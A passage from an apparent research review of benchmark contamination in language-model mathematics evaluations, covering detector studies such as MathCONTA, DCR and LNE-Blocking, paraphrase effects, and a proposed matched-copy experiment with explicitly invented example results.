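Senatorov and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B often gave the original GSM8K answers to the redefined problems. After training, the model wrote each solution as a graph of calculations and then stated an answer. Running the graphs under the new rules gave the correct result for 44.3% of problems, but only 0.2% of the stated answers were correct, and 42.0% matched the original GSM8K answers. Senatorov and colleagues took this as a sign of memorised answers, but the model may have calculated with the ordinary operators, as many models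 did in MATHEMAGIC. Changing the numbers too would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that still gave the result of ordinary arithmetic could not have recalled it from the original problem.

### Detectors on problems with known exposure

Mathis built a dataset called MathCONTA to test how well contamination detectors work on mathematics. It contains 50 problems that appear with their solutions in OpenWebMath and 50 that do not. The second group came from German textbooks, recent online posts and Mathis's own writing. Both groups have the same mix of word problems, AMC 8 and AIME competition problems, and forum questions. Mathis tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all trained on OpenWebMath.

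The detectors included Min-K% and two that need only the model's output. One, n-gram accuracy, checks whether the model can reproduce the next few tokens of a text. The other, CDD, samples 50 answers to a question and measures how closely they resemble the model's most probable answer, since a memorised solution should be worded much the same each time. Mathis used 70 of the problems to tune the detectors and the other 30 to test them.

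Across all four models, Min-K% was right 56% of the time, n-gram accuracy 53% and CDD 48%, while guessing would be right half the time. No detector did significantly better than guessing. The best result for a single model was 63%, or 19 of the 30 problems. With so few problems, a detector with a true accuracy of 60% could easily have seemed no better than chance. The study did not test CoDeC, and its results concern single problems, which are harder to classify than whole datasets.

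MathCONTA also shows that a model may gain little from seeing a solution once or a few times. When the four models reasoned in writing, they solved 28% of the problems from their training data and 20% of the new ones. The gap ranged from 6 to 12 points across models and was not significant for any of them. With 50 problems in each group, a typical gap has a standard error of more than 8 points, so this is weak evidence either way. The models solved none of the AIME problems, including the ten whose solutions were in their training data. We can therefore infer little about m from knowing that a benchmark is in the training data.

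### Training on benchmark problems

Researchers can create a known case of contamination by adding benchmark problems to a model's training. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, trained two models on the GSM8K test set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 14.5% before this training and averaged 85.3% over the last third of it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 99.3% by the same measure. Over the first third, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 59.2%, which corresponds to a memorised share of about 8% by the formula for an inflated score, compared with 98% over the last third.

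In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues continued training nine models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, adding a different kind of text at each of four levels of exposure. The added text was at most 15% of the training material, and the rest was ordinary web pages. Level 1 used material on the same topic, such as books on basic mathematics, and level 2 used papers that cite the benchmark. They define level 3 as test questions without answers and level 4 as test questions with answers. In practice, however, their level 3 used GSM8K's training problems, with answers. The table gives accuracy on the test set for four of the models.

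| Model | Before | Level 1: topic | Level 2: papers | Level 3: training problems | Level 4: test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLM 1.3B | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.6% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.5% | 63.7% | 64.3% | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 78.3% | 80.1% |

Qwen2.5 7B improved by 17.6 points after training on the test problems and by 14.1 points after training on the training problems, so most of the gain did not require the test answers. If the whole 17.6 points came from recall, the memorised share would be 43%. Using the score after training on the training problems (level 3) as the baseline gives 13%. Neither figure is exact, because the training set has more than five times as many problems as the test set and probably teaches more. For four of the five smallest models, training on the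 test problems helped less than training on the training problems.

Xu and colleagues also tested their own detector, the DCR Factor. An evaluator asks the model questions about the benchmark and its subject and marks which responses show familiarity. A set of rules combines the marks into a score from 0 to 100%. After InstructLM 1.3B was trained on the test problems, its score rose from 0% to 26.5%. The same training left Qwen2.5 72B with a score of 65.6%, down from 65.9%, even though its accuracy rose by nearly 16 points. One likely reason is that the detector counts general knowledge of the subject as a sign of contamination, and large models have more of it.

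Xu and colleagues correct accuracy by multiplying it by one minus the DCR Factor. Before any added exposure, this lowers the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B to 21.9% and that of Qwen2.5 7B to 38.0%. It seems unlikely that the much larger model is that much worse at school mathematics.

### Original and paraphrased test questions

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, August 2026), from the same group as *LNE-Blocking*, has a better control. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-4-E2B and Pythia-12B on 660 GSM8K training problems mixed with 1,840 general examples, which produced clean models already adapted to the style of the problems. They then trained a copy of each model further on 660 test problems, again mixed with general examples, and held out the other 659 test problems.

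Hou and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each test question to estimate how often a model solved it. For Llama-2-7B, average accuracy over all 1,319 questions rose from 22% in the clean model to 54% in the contaminated copy. If average accuracy on the 659 unleaked questions stayed the same, accuracy on the leaked ones must have risen by about 65 points, to 87%. However, the contaminated copy had more training, so some of the gain could come from extra practice.

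In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained the models on paraphrases of the test questions but tested them on the originals. The paraphrases kept the same numbers, worked solutions and answers. The table shows how much contamination changed the probability of solving a question. Each figure is an average of absolute changes, so it includes some losses and sampling noise as well as gains. It also gives equal weight to groups of questions that are easy, medium or hard for the clean model.

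| Model | Trained on original questions | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Paraphrased questions had 70% to 89% of the effect of the originals. This supports counting reworded copies as contamination, although the models might have gained less if the solutions had been reworded too.

Hou and colleagues did not measure detection directly, but they tested their earlier method, LNE-Blocking. It uses the model's certainty about its answer to estimate how contaminated each question is, then suppresses the most probable tokens accordingly. The method moved all three models slightly closer to their clean behaviour with the original questions, but further from it with the paraphrases. They suggest that contamination is harder to estimate when the test question differs from the one in training. Lan, Cao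 and colleagues likewise report in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that current detectors perform poorly on paraphrased contamination. They also find that a model's written reasoning hides its memorisation, which is another reason to require direct answers when looking for an inversion.

Paraphrasing should affect an inversion less than it affects text searches or probability tests, because an inversion is found by comparing accuracy on isolated arithmetic with accuracy on full problems. If a model trained on a paraphrase can recall the answer when given the original, its full-problem score rises whether or not those tests detect the contamination.

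Tests that use deliberate contamination may overstate how well detectors work. In the August 2026 study, the contaminated models' sampled answers to leaked questions closely followed their most probable answers, the pattern CDD is designed to detect. On MathCONTA, where exposure happened naturally in a huge body of text, CDD did no better than guessing.

### An experiment to validate the inversion

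*DCR*, *LNE-Blocking* and *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* all measured accuracy on full problems before and after contamination, and they show that contamination with test answers can raise it a great deal. None of them measured accuracy on isolated arithmetic, so they don't show how often contamination causes lower accuracy on isolated arithmetic than on full problems, or how often clean models show the same pattern.

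An experiment could measure both rates by training matched copies of the same model. The starting models should have public training data, so that the experimenter can confirm that GSM8K's test problems are absent. The experimenter would split the test set at random into two halves and train copies on the same ordinary text, with different additions:

| Copy | Added text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
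| Control | New problems in the same style, with solutions | Measures how often clean models show an inversion |
| Full leak | Half of the test problems, with solutions | Measures how often contamination produces one |
| Final answers only | The same half, with only the final numbers | Prevents the model from learning the arithmetic from the solutions |
| Questions only | The same half, without answers | Measures the effect of familiar wording |
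| Paraphrases | The same half, reworded, with solutions | Tests whether rewording affects the inversion |

All copies should have the same amount of training. Some should be trained on the other half of the test set, so that each problem is leaked to some copies and new to others. Differences in difficulty between the halves would then cancel out.

The number of repetitions should range from one to many. After heavy training, a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with 99.3% on the full problems, would show an inversion unless its arithmetic were almost perfect, so light exposure is a more useful test. A model that formulates 80% of problems correctly and gets 35% of the arithmetic right when answering directly would need to have memorised about 10% of the answers to show an inversion. If half of the test set had leaked, it would need to have memorised about a fifth of the leaked answers.

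Each copy would answer every full problem and its isolated arithmetic, both directly and with written reasoning. The experimenter would calculate the inversion gap for each copy and apply McNemar's test. Here are invented results for 120 copies:

| | Significant inversion | No significant inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated copies | 36 | 24 |
| Clean copies | 6 | 54 |

The true positive rate is 36/60, or 60%, and the false positive rate is 6/60, or 10%. With the 30% starting probability used earlier, an inversion would raise the probability of contamination to 72%. Requiring a larger gap would lower both rates, so the experimenter could report both for a range of thresholds. Running CoDeC, Min-K% and a completion test on the same copies would show whether the inversion detects any contamination that the other three miss.

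The number of clean copies limits how precisely the experiment can measure the false positive rate. If none of 20 clean copies showed an inversion, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 copies, the upper bound would be about 5%. Copies of one starting model also share its strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic, so using many different starting models is better than using many copies of a few.

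The computing time seems manageable. Xu and colleagues report that one pass of training with Qwen2.5 7B takes 4.67 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training 120 copies of that size for three passes each would take about 1,700 processor hours. Imitating natural contamination by adding the test problems early in pre-training, then training on trillions of other tokens, would take far longer. A compromise would be to add the problems to a partly trained model and continue its pre-training for a while, which would show whether an inversion lasts after further training on other text.
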